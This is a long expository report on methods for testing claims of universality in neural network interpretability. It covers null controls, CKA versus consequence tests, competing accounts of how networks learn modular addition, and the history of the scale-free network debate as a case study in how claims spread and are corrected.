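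Seeds need some care because one number often controls several sources of randomness. *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (2026) separates them by starting its adapters from either the same or different random A matrices, while keeping the division of the data, the order of the examples and the random dropout the same. Any difference between the two groups must then come from the starting weights. The comparison by Nikolich and colleagues isolates the training objective in the same way.

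Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. Grid cells appeared only with both the right kind of target and the right width, so a study that started from an unsuitable target and changed only the width would have found none. After the single-factor comparisons, it is worth also training networks with all the factors drawn at random from stated ranges. Comparing existing models from different companies is a rough substitute that avoids training new ones, but those models differ in many ways at once, and many have overlapping training data. A structure that appears in all of them is probably not a quirk of one design, but if it is missing from some, researchers can't tell from the comparison which difference is responsible.

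Researchers should report the share of networks that show the structure, with its uncertainty, separately for each factor they varied. If 45 of 50 independent networks show it, the share is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. Networks fine-tuned from the same base model should count as one network, or the analysis should model their correlation. Researchers should also describe the exceptions, since the structure may depend on the optimiser if all five failures used the same one rather than being scattered across several.

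Repeating a training run is affordable for small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides nine extra training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, so anyone can test whether a finding holds across ten random seeds at each size without training anything. Almost no one can afford repeated runs of the largest models, so a claim about them will usually rest on one run per design.

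## Testing a structure by its consequences

A pattern can fit the data, beat its chance baseline, be absent from untrained networks and recur with every new seed, and still reveal little about what a network computes. A consequence test goes beyond describing the pattern by checking something else that must be true if the structure is real, and that played no part in finding it. For instance, if two networks share a feature, changing that feature should affect both networks' outputs in the same way.

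### A model of nothing

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses an extreme case to show how a descriptive test can go wrong. Scientists often try to describe a complicated system with a few variables. A standard requirement for such a reduced model is closure, which means that the variables' future can be predicted from those variables alone. A model whose only variable is always zero meets this requirement, because the prediction that the variable will stay at zero is always right, but the model contains no information about the system.

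This empty model passed a closure test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. On the other five, it failed only for a numerical reason: the original equations are undefined at the point the software used for the zero state. More data would not expose the model as empty, because its prediction is correct from every starting point.

The paper therefore adds a second test. A researcher chooses some measurable quantities beforehand, reconstructs the full state from the reduced variables, and checks how much of the variation in those quantities the reconstruction preserves. A model that preserves all of it scores 1. A model that maps every state to the same point scores 0 or less, and with a threshold of 0.5, the test rejected that model on all 129 systems.

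The paper uses three rates to evaluate a descriptive test:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty or wrong candidates that the test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass an independent consequence test.

On 24 constructed systems with known answers, the closure test accepted all 24 correct models but also 47 of the 72 null models, a null acceptance rate of 0.65. Adding the second test reduced that rate to zero, and all the correct models were still accepted.

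The positive rate matters because a test that rejects everything also has a null acceptance rate of zero. On the 129 chaotic systems, the two tests together accepted none of the models that the paper's own search produced. The search covers only flat subspaces, while these systems move along curved paths. The evidence that the tests can accept a good model therefore comes only from the constructed systems.

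### A mapping that CKA cannot check

A researcher who wants to apply an interpretation of one network to another needs a mapping that pairs directions in the first with directions in the second. CKA measures the overall geometric similarity between two sets of representations without using a mapping, so it cannot show whether a mapping is right.

Suppose network B is an exact copy of the two-pixel network from the start of this report. The correct mapping leaves every vector where it is. If we rotate the mapping by 90 degrees, it pairs the brightness direction in one network with the left-right direction in the other, so it is wrong about both features. CKA is 1 before and after. The quantity that changes is R², the share of B's variance that the mapping predicts. After the rotation, each centred vector lands √2 times its own length away from its target, so the squared error is twice the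 variance and

$$R^2 = 1 - 2 = -1.$$

Real networks gave nearly the same result. *Null Controls* fitted linear mappings between layers of Pythia language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters and scored them on held-out text. The genuine mappings had a median R² of 0.82 and a median CKA of 0.61. After a random rotation, R² was −0.96 and CKA was still 0.61.

The consequence test changes the first model's activity at one position in a text, uses the mapping to convert that change into one for the second model, and applies it there. If the mapping is right, the two models' predictions should shift in similar ways. The median correlation between the shifts was 0.80 for the genuine mappings and within 0.01 of zero for each type of null mapping. The test accepted the genuine mapping in all four configurations of models and layers and rejected all 20 null mappings. The descriptive rule,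 which accepted a mapping if either R² or CKA was above 0.5, accepted 12 of the 20 null mappings.

CKA caused most of those errors, since R² alone would have accepted only two of the nulls. But one type of null, a mapping fitted on disjoint text, had a median R² of 0.65, although its interventions had almost no correlation. When the experiment was repeated with protein models, the genuine mappings had a median R² of only 0.47. No single R² threshold would have accepted the genuine mappings and rejected the nulls in both experiments.

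More data helps with R² but not with CKA, which does not depend on the mapping. When *Null Controls* computed R² on the same data used for fitting, the share of nulls accepted fell from 80% with eight inputs to 20% with 8,192.

The Pythia models are closely related and share a vocabulary, so their agreement is weak evidence about networks in general. The test also requires a shared vocabulary, because it compares predictions for the same tokens. To test the Platonic hypothesis this way, a researcher would need a vision model and a language model with a common output, such as a choice from one list of labels.

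### Features that pass every null

The same paper tested the labels that researchers give to SAE features. It labelled each feature with the next token whose frequency rose by the largest factor when the feature was active. This factor is the token's enrichment. If "York" comes next at one position in 1,000 overall, but at one in 20 when a feature is active, its enrichment is 50. The descriptive test required an enrichment above 4.

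This test rejected all 16 nulls, which included random directions and scrambled features. But the nulls were easy to reject. None had an enrichment above 1.2, while the strongest real features were above 130.

The consequence test subtracts a feature's contribution from the model's activity and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Predictions should worsen more where the feature's labelled token comes next than elsewhere, by more than 1.96 standard errors. Of the 600 most enriched features in two Pythia models, 405 could be tested and compared with controls. The consequence agreement rate was 0.45 for these features and 0.005 for control features with similar activity but different labels.

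The labels are informative, since the controls almost never passed. But more than half of the strongly enriched features did not show the effect that their label suggests, though the test may have missed it in some of them. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers also removed directions calculated to influence the labelled token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the enriched features passed. In one layer of the larger model, removing such a direction had the wrong relative effect 93% of the time, so a failure there is hard to interpret. The 90% figure may also overstate the test's sensitivity to features, because features with weaker effects are harder to detect than directions chosen for their influence.

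A different intervention, switching a feature on where it was normally inactive, supported a higher share of the labels (65%), and 30% failed both tests. The analysis also changed after a first run, which had given 0.46 for the features and 0.07 for the controls. If features with too little data count as failures, the 0.45 falls to 0.31. Any such rate should therefore be reported with the intervention and exclusions that produced it.

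### Does every network learn one algorithm?

Consequence tests can be sharper in small networks, where researchers can try to work out the whole computation. The task they use most is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face with n hours. In many networks trained on this task, the vectors that represent the numbers lie on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this a robust regularity across studies.

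Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested whether networks learn one algorithm for a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining reorderings of five or six items. They proposed that a network represents each of its two inputs as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so adding two numbers means rotating by one angle and then the other.

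Chughtai and colleagues distinguished weak universality, in which all networks follow the same principles, from strong universality, in which the same features and circuits appear every time. Networks trained on seven tasks all seemed to use the matrix algorithm, but they learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of sets, depending on the random seed. The researchers concluded that the evidence supported weak universality but not strong universality.

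*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then reported two algorithms behind similar circles. Both place each input number a at an angle of wa, where w is 2πk/n and the whole number k sets the spacing. The "clock" adds the two angles. The "pizza" takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle, and doubles the midpoint's angle.

Take 5 + 9 with n = 12 and 30 degrees per number. The numbers lie at 150° and 270°. The clock adds these to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is 2. The midpoint for the pizza is

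$$\frac{(-0.87,\ 0.5) + (0,\ -1)}{2} = (-0.43,\ -0.25),$$

which lies at 210°, half a unit from the centre. Doubling 210° also gives 420°, and again the answer is 2.

The difference appears when several sums have the same answer.

| Sum | Angles | Clock: strength of the answer 2 | Pizza: strength of the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 9 | 150°, 270° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 120°, 300° | 1 | 0 |

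In the last row the points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. In general, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c the scores

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Unlike the clock's score, the pizza's score depends on the distance between the inputs. A pizza network can make up for weak scores on one circle by using several circles with different spacing, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close on another. In one such network with n = 59, Zhong and colleagues got 33% accuracy from a single circle and 91% from three.

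*The Clock and the Pizza* used the scores to tell the two algorithms apart. In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from each isolated circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who tried only the clock formula might have concluded that it roughly fit. The paper also measured whether small changes to either input vector affect the output in the same way, as they should if the network uses only the vectors' sum. This symmetry was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

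Zhong and colleagues varied how much each network could use attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer give some inputs more weight than others. Networks with little attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with more tended to learn the clock algorithm.

Even the circle was less common than the word "regularity" suggests. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, met the strict criterion for circular vectors. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the comparison of clock and pizza leaves those networks out.

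### Evidence that fits two theories

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) soon challenged the matrix algorithm too. It trained the same kind of network on the same reordering tasks, but found that the networks sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that put item 3 in first place. A reordering can be identified from enough of the cosets it belongs to, without any matrix multiplication.

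Their simplest example uses the fact that every reordering is either even or odd, depending on the number of swaps it takes. Two reorderings combine into an even one if they are both even or both odd. One neuron receives +1 if the first input is even and −1 if it is odd, plus −1 if the second input is even and +1 if it is odd. These contributions cancel exactly when the combined reordering is even. Otherwise they add up to +2 or −2, and the neuron outputs zero in place of the −2, as it does for any negative value.

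This account predicts that replacing that rule with the absolute value, which turns −2 into +2, should improve the network, even though it never trained that way. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it at 100%, as the theory predicts.

According to Stander and colleagues, most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits the coset explanation equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. Chughtai and colleagues had also intervened on their networks by removing the components that were important under their theory. Performance collapsed, but the coset explanation predicts much the same result. The matrix algorithm does not predict the improvement seen with the absolute value.

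### Agreement at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem into smaller ones. For example, to compute 5 + 9 modulo 12, we can find the sum's remainder when divided by 3 and by 4, which is 2 in both cases. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2, so the answer is 2.

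A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, but each circle still narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie near each other on it. The sets from circles with different spacings overlap only around the right answer. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of different spacings a network needs should grow only as the logarithm of n. Their clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all closely followed this prediction. But networks with one hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the numbers learn about n/2 spacings instead, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

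*On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further and argues that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally. It compared 703 networks of each type. In both clock and pizza networks, most first-layer neurons responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' two measures always separated the types. Yet the paper's statistics show a large difference in gradient symmetry between the types, so the claim that they are "nearly the same" fits the first layer better than the whole computation.

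The paper concludes that all these networks learn the same surface, a torus, or a linear projection of it. The torus here is just the two input circles side by side, with four coordinates. In a network without trained attention, the first layer takes a weighted sum of the two input vectors before applying its non-linear rule. If the numbers lie on circles, that sum must be a projection of the torus. The finding is therefore informative mainly for networks with trained attention, which could have learned something else.

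Whether modular addition supports universality thus depends on the level of description.

| Level | Do networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Which spacings they use | No, this varies with the seed |
| Whether the numbers lie on circles | Often, but with many exceptions |
| How they combine the two inputs | Partly, and researchers dispute how much |
| Narrowing the answer down with several spacings | Yes, in the circular networks examined |

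A claim that holds only in the last row doesn't help someone transfer an intervention, which requires agreement in the first three rows. Agreement is also easier to find at higher levels, because they leave out the details that differ. *Null Controls* warns of the "vacuous repair", in which someone saves a failed claim by weakening it until it is trivially true, such as "All networks that add correctly somehow combine their inputs". The account by McCracken and colleagues avoids this because it predicts how the number of spacings grows, and that prediction could have failed.

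### When incompatible explanations pass

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one the permitted evidence allows. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. In all cases, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, one circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the same network.

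A network with two units shows how this happens. It outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first unit adds the inputs. The second adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

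One explanation is that the network computes two facts, "at least one" (unit 1 minus unit 2) and "both" (unit 2), and checks that the first is true and the second false. Another is that it counts the ones and checks whether the count is 1. The usual causal test replaces an intermediate value with its value from a different input. If we run the network on (1, 1) but take "both" from (0, 0), the output changes to 1, as the first explanation predicts. If we replace the count, which the two units represent together, the output becomes that of the other input, as the second explanation predicts. Both explanations pass this test, although they differ on which intermediate values the network computes.

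*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result about causal abstraction. In this method, a researcher looks for an alignment map that links the variables of a proposed algorithm to patterns of activity in the network, then checks whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm.

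Intuitively, different inputs usually leave different patterns of activity, so a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table that assigns each pattern whatever value the algorithm needs. The map then does the computing, just as a probe can learn sentiment from a random BERT. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the position paper on untrained controls, points out that both lines of work yield explanations even for random networks.

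If the maps were unrestricted, the claim that all networks learn the same algorithm would be true of every algorithm at once, so a clock network, for example, would also count as a pizza network.

### What makes a causal test informative

The most common restriction allows only linear maps, on the assumption that networks encode features as directions. This rules out lookup tables, but the assumption may be false. Sutter and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates, since researchers who drop linearity have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. A reasonable response is to fix the permitted complexity in advance and repeat the search on random networks with the same limit. If the search also succeeds there, the permitted maps are too flexible.

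*Null Controls* used several of these protections in its mapping test. It used linear maps and fitted them to ordinary activity rather than to the results of the interventions. The rotated nulls were also linear, so the genuine mapping could not outperform them by being more flexible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of non-identifiability that need different remedies. The first is underspecification, where the observations are too weak to distinguish between explanations. This mostly affects probes and SAEs, and limiting the class of explanations helps, for example by preferring the smallest one that works. The second is overdetermination, where several pathways in the network can each produce the behaviour. Removing one may then change nothing, because another compensates. Choosing the smallest explanation would hide the other pathways, so the remedy is more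 targeted interventions, such as disabling the pathways separately and together.

Neither remedy guarantees a unique answer. For the two-unit network, a researcher could report both explanations, or say which one is more useful for predicting the effect of a particular intervention. A claim of universality also requires using the same class of maps, complexity limit and interventions in every network. Otherwise a researcher could find the "same" algorithm everywhere by choosing a different map each time.

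## How claims of universality spread and get corrected

A correction changes a field only if the people who repeat the original claim hear about the correction and recognise that it applies to them. In network science, people had trouble recognising this because "scale-free" had no fixed meaning.

### One name for several claims

By February 2018, the 1999 paper by Barabási and Albert had more than 30,000 citations, according to *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks*, a Quanta Magazine news article about Broido and Clauset's survey. Some researchers called a network "scale-free" if it had a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3. Others used the term for a network produced by preferential attachment, for one with any power law at all, or for one that followed a power law over part of its range. A researcher who found a roughly straight line on part of a plot could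 therefore call a network scale-free, and readers could take that to mean that preferential attachment had built it.

The early way of reading plots also made the claim hard to refute. In a January 2018 blog post, Holme recalls that researchers dismissed a bend at low degrees because a power law concerns the tail, and a bend at the highest degrees because the network was finite. Only the middle of the plot could count against a power law. Holme thinks the rough methods did less harm than the claim that those methods had established exact statistical relationships.

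Physicists were also ready to believe the idea. Power laws had been central to the theory of phase transitions, then to fractals, and then to self-organised criticality, the theory that many systems tune themselves to a critical point. The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Quanta Magazine that physics has a "power law religion". Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, had argued in *Revisiting "Scale-Free" Networks* (2005) that many researchers inferred a universal architecture from power laws, although many mechanisms easily generate power laws and a system's architecture depends on its own constraints.

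As the evidence weakened, some physicists moved to the broader claim that networks have heavy tails. The physicist Alessandro Vespignani said this was the important question, since many properties of scale-free networks carry over to heavy-tailed ones. Duncan Watts, a network scientist, objected that the claim "slowly morphs to conform to all the evidence" while its original name still makes it sound surprising. He added that the class of heavy-tailed networks similar enough to scale-free ones to share those properties is not especially broad. Vespignani's position is reasonable as a new claim, but it needs its own definition and tests.

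### The engineers' correction

The claim that the Internet has an "Achilles' heel", central hubs whose loss would break it apart, reached the cover of *Nature* in July 2000. In 2004, a paper by engineers showed why a power-law degree distribution doesn't imply such hubs. Fifteen years later, Alderson and colleagues judged that paper's impact "largely a success" among Internet researchers and "largely a failure" in network science.

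Network engineers found the paper's point obvious and were surprised that anyone needed to write it down. Internet researchers mostly stopped using scale-free models for the physical network, and in 2016 their main professional society gave the paper a Test of Time award. Researchers who still liked the models moved on to virtual networks such as Facebook friendships. The engineers' papers for mathematicians were generally well received, but their attempts to persuade physicists and network scientists were "mostly futile". By July 2019 the original Achilles' heel publications together had over 10,000 citations, and nobody had retracted them.

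Alderson and colleagues blame the myth's persistence on the separation between network science and engineering. In 2005 a report by the US National Research Council had described network science as distinct from both network technology and network research, so network scientists had little reason to read engineering conference papers. The two groups also used some words differently. Network scientists used "architecture" to mean the pattern of connections, while engineers used it to mean the protocols that govern how the parts interact. This explanation is plausible, but Alderson and colleagues are assessing their own work, and they describe their evidence that the myth persists as anecdotal. Some of the 10,000 citations must also come from critics.

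### The exchange of 2018

Broido and Clauset posted their survey in January 2018. Quanta Magazine covered it in February, and *The Atlantic*'s website reprinted the article. Barabási wrote in a tweet about Broido and Clauset that "every 5 years someone is shocked to re-discover" that pure power laws do not fit many networks. But he had said in his 2002 book *Linked* that most complex networks follow a power law, usually with an exponent between 2 and 3.

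On 6 March, Barabási published a longer reply, complaining that Quanta Magazine had accepted the survey's conclusions "without reservations" and that an unrefereed preprint had received more press than the original discovery ever did. The first complaint is unfair, since the article includes objections from both Barabási and Vespignani. The second is doubtful, because scale-free networks had been the subject of several magazine cover stories.

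The technical part of Barabási's reply was more useful. It drew on the preprint's last appendix, which reported tests on simulated networks. Of the networks grown by preferential attachment, 38% did not reach even the "Weakest" category and none reached the "Strongest", while about half of the purely random networks passed as "Weak". The random networks' success matters less because those categories are easy to pass, but the failures of the preferential-attachment networks are a real problem. Two years later, van der Hoorn and colleagues published a detailed version of the same criticism.

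In response to the comparison with a falling feather, Clauset said that anyone who watched 1,000 objects fall would clearly see both gravity and air resistance. But nearly 1,000 networks had shown no such dominant effect.

The dispute surprised Holme, who thought it had subsided long ago. By January 2018, conference talks announcing new scale-free networks had become rare. Holme suspects that the argument returned partly as "collective soul searching" while network science moved from complexity science towards data science. Clauset, however, told Quanta Magazine that many students still thought the ubiquity of power laws was settled. Both may be right, since specialists can stop making a claim at conferences while students still learn it from textbooks and older papers.

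When the journal version of the survey appeared in March 2019, the preprint had over 50 citations, or about 43 a year. The 1999 paper had averaged about 1,600 a year up to 2018. The ratio overstates the imbalance, because new papers collect citations slowly at first and the older paper's total includes citations from papers that criticize it. Still, a newcomer following references would find the claim far more often than the correction.

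### A prize-winning paper and its critics

Interpretability is a smaller field, and a claim and its correction often appear in the same venues. Park and colleagues posted their paper on the geometry of concepts on 3 June 2024. It won the best paper award at a mechanistic interpretability workshop that summer. In 2025, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose it for an oral presentation, which only 1.8% of submissions received.

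The critics first posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum, then published *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* in the blog track of the same ICLR conference on 28 April 2025. On their conference slide, they mention the paper's oral presentation and prize before writing "We undermine their conclusions". So the paper's success gave the critics a reason to test it and a way to attract readers.

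In their slides for the talk, Park and colleagues also included a comparison with shuffled vectors as a control. They had last revised the preprint in February 2025, but the dates don't show whether the criticism prompted the new baselines. The critics' verdict of "trivially true" was also too strong, so someone who read only the two abstracts would have seen two opposite overstatements.

### How the weight-subspace claim grew

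Kaushik and colleagues described the scope of the weight-subspace hypothesis differently across the first version of their paper and their project page.

| Place | Wording | Scope it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Project page, headline | "Chaos Converges into Order" | Networks in general |
| Project page, implications | Explains why cheap fine-tuning works "across architectures" | Any architecture |
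| Abstract | "regardless of initialization, task, or domain", but "within shared architectures" | Any starting weights, one architecture at a time |
| Caption of the first figure | "500 randomly initialized ViT models" (vision transformers) | Independent starts |
| Main text | "Pretrained" models from a public repository; comparison between architectures left open | Mostly fine-tunes of a shared base |

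The narrowest description is in the part that the fewest people read. Within days, readers in an online discussion worked out that most of the models shared a base model, and that the few image classifiers trained from scratch were the more interesting evidence. The broad version of the claim also spread there. One participant compared finding the shared subspace to discovering pi and imagined building it into computer chips.

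That same month, *Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity* (2025), a paper by other researchers, described its approach as "grounded in" the hypothesis. Relying on the hypothesis does little harm here, because the method divides up parameters inside one model and doesn't need independent networks to share structure.

A later citation extended the claim to different architectures. *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (2026) cites the result as evidence for subspaces shared across "datasets, initializations, tasks and architectures". It then suggests that a program for generating network weights might use one set of coordinates for many architectures. But Kaushik and colleagues compared only models with the same architecture, and wrote that no current method could compare subspaces between different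 ones. The position paper calls the discovery "still preliminary", but that caveat is about how certain the result is and doesn't correct the error about which models were compared.

### Citing the Platonic hypothesis

Three other groups that measure similarity between networks reused, adapted or criticised the calibration of Gröger and colleagues in 2026, the year it appeared.

Papers that mention the hypothesis in passing are less affected. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues for the claim that independently trained models often approximate "a task-determined canonical form", but add that the degree of convergence depends on size, architecture and training data, and that the hypothesis fails in some settings. This is more careful than the original claim, but "canonical form" is still a strong term given the low scores between images and text.

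*Beyond Language* (2026) presents new results to support its claim of a "universal" structure. It used 324 inputs, which express 18 concepts in different formats, to find a "reasoning subspace" in each of several language models. Even GPT-2 and Llama, which differ in architecture, data and vocabulary, had similarity scores above 0.77 on both of its measures. Its test on held-out concepts is a good check that the subspace isn't just fitted to particular concepts, but the scores between models need a different check because the subspaces in both models come from the same 18 concepts. A researcher could measure the chance level by shuffling the concept labels separately in each model, repeating the whole extraction and scoring the similarity again.

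A handful of papers cannot show how the field as a whole cites the hypothesis. That would take a systematic count.

### What a systematic count can show

In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced 675 citations among 242 papers on the claim that a protein called beta amyloid injures muscle in the disease inclusion body myositis. Of the citations to the original experimental data, 94% went to papers that supported the claim and 6% to papers that weakened or contradicted it.

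Greenberg distinguished several processes. In citation bias, authors overlooked contrary data. In amplification, papers with no data of their own repeated the claim and multiplied the routes that led back to it. The 675 citations formed more than 220,000 supporting chains. Some authors also turned a hypothesis into a fact, or changed what a source had found, merely by citing it. The position paper's addition of "architectures" resembles this last process.

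Greenberg studied one claim in one branch of medicine, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the method would transfer easily. A researcher could collect every paper that cites the weight-subspace hypothesis, record how broadly each one states it, and count how many mention the shared base models.

The best-known account for machine learning is *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt. They describe four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and choosing technical terms with misleading everyday meanings. They give examples of each habit but do not measure how common the habits are.

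### Names, plots and borrowed physics

A memorable name may help a claim spread whether or not the claim is true, but the evidence for this is all anecdotal. Li and colleagues describe a "concept universe" with "atomic" structure and "crystals", and call larger patterns a brain and a galaxy. These names are easier to remember than the finding that the first search for crystals turned up mostly noise. Critics choose memorable names too. "Aristotelian" is as catchy as "Platonic", and Barabási complained that the title *Scale-free networks are rare* was designed to get attention.

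Readers who see a striking plot rarely learn how many dull ones there were. In a comment on the forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a researcher reports looking at about 2,000 clusters of features in the language model Mistral-7B. Only two seemed clearly interesting, the days of the week and the months of the year. If one random cluster in 1,000 looked like a ring, a search of this size would find about two by chance.

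The order of the points can separate a real ring from a lucky one. Twelve points can be arranged around a circle in

$$\frac{11!}{2} \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

ways, ignoring rotations and reflections. A circle of months in calendar order is therefore not a chance find, even after 2,000 attempts. The mistake would be to treat the months as typical of how a model stores concepts, when two clusters in 2,000 is a tenth of one per cent.

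Terms from physics can raise expectations that the evidence does not meet. In physics, "universality" comes with a rule for deciding which systems belong to a class. Clauset thinks physicists use analogies with gravity to excuse their models from strict tests. Vespignani sees the same habit as a strength and calls physicists "artists of approximation" who look for an organising principle first. Keller's article and these interviews make it plausible that the borrowed language mattered, but nobody in the debate measured how much.

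### Cheap patterns and expensive controls

There is better evidence for the cost of controls, because Kaushik and colleagues give it as a reason for their choice of models. They downloaded hundreds of fine-tunes, which meant "no training costs whatsoever", and ran everything on a single graphics card. They also wrote that the cost of training image classifiers from scratch limited how many they could include, and the first version of their paper had only five. Anyone could therefore quickly reproduce the pattern in another collection of fine-tunes, but the control that mattered required training many new networks.

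The concept-geometry dispute shows the same effect in reverse. Park and colleagues had made their code public, so the critics needed only new word lists, and no training, to run their control. This probably helps explain why the control appeared within a year.

Preprints and forums speed up both claims and criticism, but they also let outdated figures circulate. In a commentary published in the same journal as the final survey, Holme says that 57% of Broido and Clauset's data sets belong to at least one scale-free category, while the final paper gives 51%. The higher figure probably comes from an earlier version. Slower publication does not reliably correct claims, though. The paper on crystals and galaxies was accepted after six weeks of journal review and requested changes, but the published version still reports a power law without comparing it with other curves.

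### How fast corrections arrive

Corrections seem to come much faster for neural networks than they did for complex systems.

| Claim | Published | Early public challenge | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albatrosses make Lévy flights | 1996 | 2007 | 11 years |
| Scale-free networks are common | 1999 | 2003 | 4 years |
| The Internet has an Achilles' heel | 2000 | 2004 | 4 years |
| Platonic hypothesis | 2024 | 2026 | About 2 years |
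| Concept geometry | June 2024 | By April 2025 | Under 11 months |
| Weight subspaces | December 2025 | December 2025 | Days |

The 2003 challenge was James Jones and Mark Handcock's statistical test of sexual contact networks, which Holme thinks was probably the first of its kind. Criticism in network science therefore came in less than a decade, but it took ten years to get a standard test and more than eighteen for someone to apply that test to hundreds of networks. No comparable survey exists yet for most claims about neural networks, so the short delays in the table measure how soon somebody objected, not how soon the field changed its mind. The table also omits false claims that nobody has challenged.

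Bold claims did at least prompt work that improved them. The dispute over scale-free networks produced a standard fitting procedure, a large test collection and a more precise definition of "scale-free". Kaushik and colleagues added more networks trained from scratch, and their group's follow-up paper makes a narrower claim.

The universality claim in *Zoom In* has also become more specific. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) calls it a useful heuristic that "lacks operational specification" and proposes that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. Rotations preserve angles, so this version is wrong if the angles between features differ from one network to another. Under this version, activations should also look alike after alignment while weights should not, which is hard to reconcile with a universal weight subspace. The evidence so far comes from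 a two-layer model and Pythia-70M.

It is harder to say whether the bold wording was necessary. A modest claim about fine-tunes of one base model might have drawn fewer readers and tests, but it would have needed less correction.

### Remedies that people have tried

Shared test data has worked well. Clauset's research group assembled an index of more than 4,000 networks, and other researchers have since tested the survey's methods on data from the survey itself. Critics no longer need to collect their own networks or argue from a few favourable ones. The repeated Pythia training runs could provide similar shared data for testing claims about language models.

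Rewarding corrections has had a more local effect. The engineers' award came from their own community, which already agreed with them. ICLR's blog track did put the critique in front of the audience that had heard the original talk. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest changing what reviewers reward by having them ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job, for example by leaving out their negative results. If so, the review process is penalising honesty.

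Clearer terms take the least work of any remedy but are perhaps the hardest to spread. Holme's proposal to separate "statistical" from "emergent" scale-freeness would have prevented some of the arguments of 2018, but it works only if authors adopt both words. Revised preprints are similarly limited because they reach only the people who open them. Kaushik and colleagues have posted a new version, but the position paper from May still describes subspaces shared across architectures.
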